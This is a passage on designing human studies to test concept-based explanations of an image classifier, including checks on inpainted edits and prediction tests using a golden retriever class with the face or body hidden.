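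Viewers can also notice things the researcher wasn't looking for, such as the human hands in HU-MCD's concepts for the tailed frog. To make this more likely, a study could hide the class name and ask viewers to list everything the example images have in common, instead of asking whether they show a face. It could also include photographs that barely activate the concept. If the example images show dogs' heads on a lawn and these photographs show dogs' heads indoors, viewers have reason to suspect that the concept depends on the lawn.

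People can check the edited photographs after an intervention. They can easily see whether the inpainting program has painted a second face, in which case a measured drop in the logit means little. Klotz and colleagues used human checks this way when they edited images of birds.

Prediction tests could also focus on the face. Viewers would study an explanation of the golden retriever class, then predict the classifier's answers for new photographs, each shown complete, with the face hidden, and with the body hidden. A control group would do the same with an explanation in which the concepts' importances had been shuffled. If both groups predicted equally well, they would be relying on their own ideas about dogs. If the group with the real explanation did clearly better on the versions with hidden parts, viewers in that group would have learned something from it about how the classifier uses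 the face.
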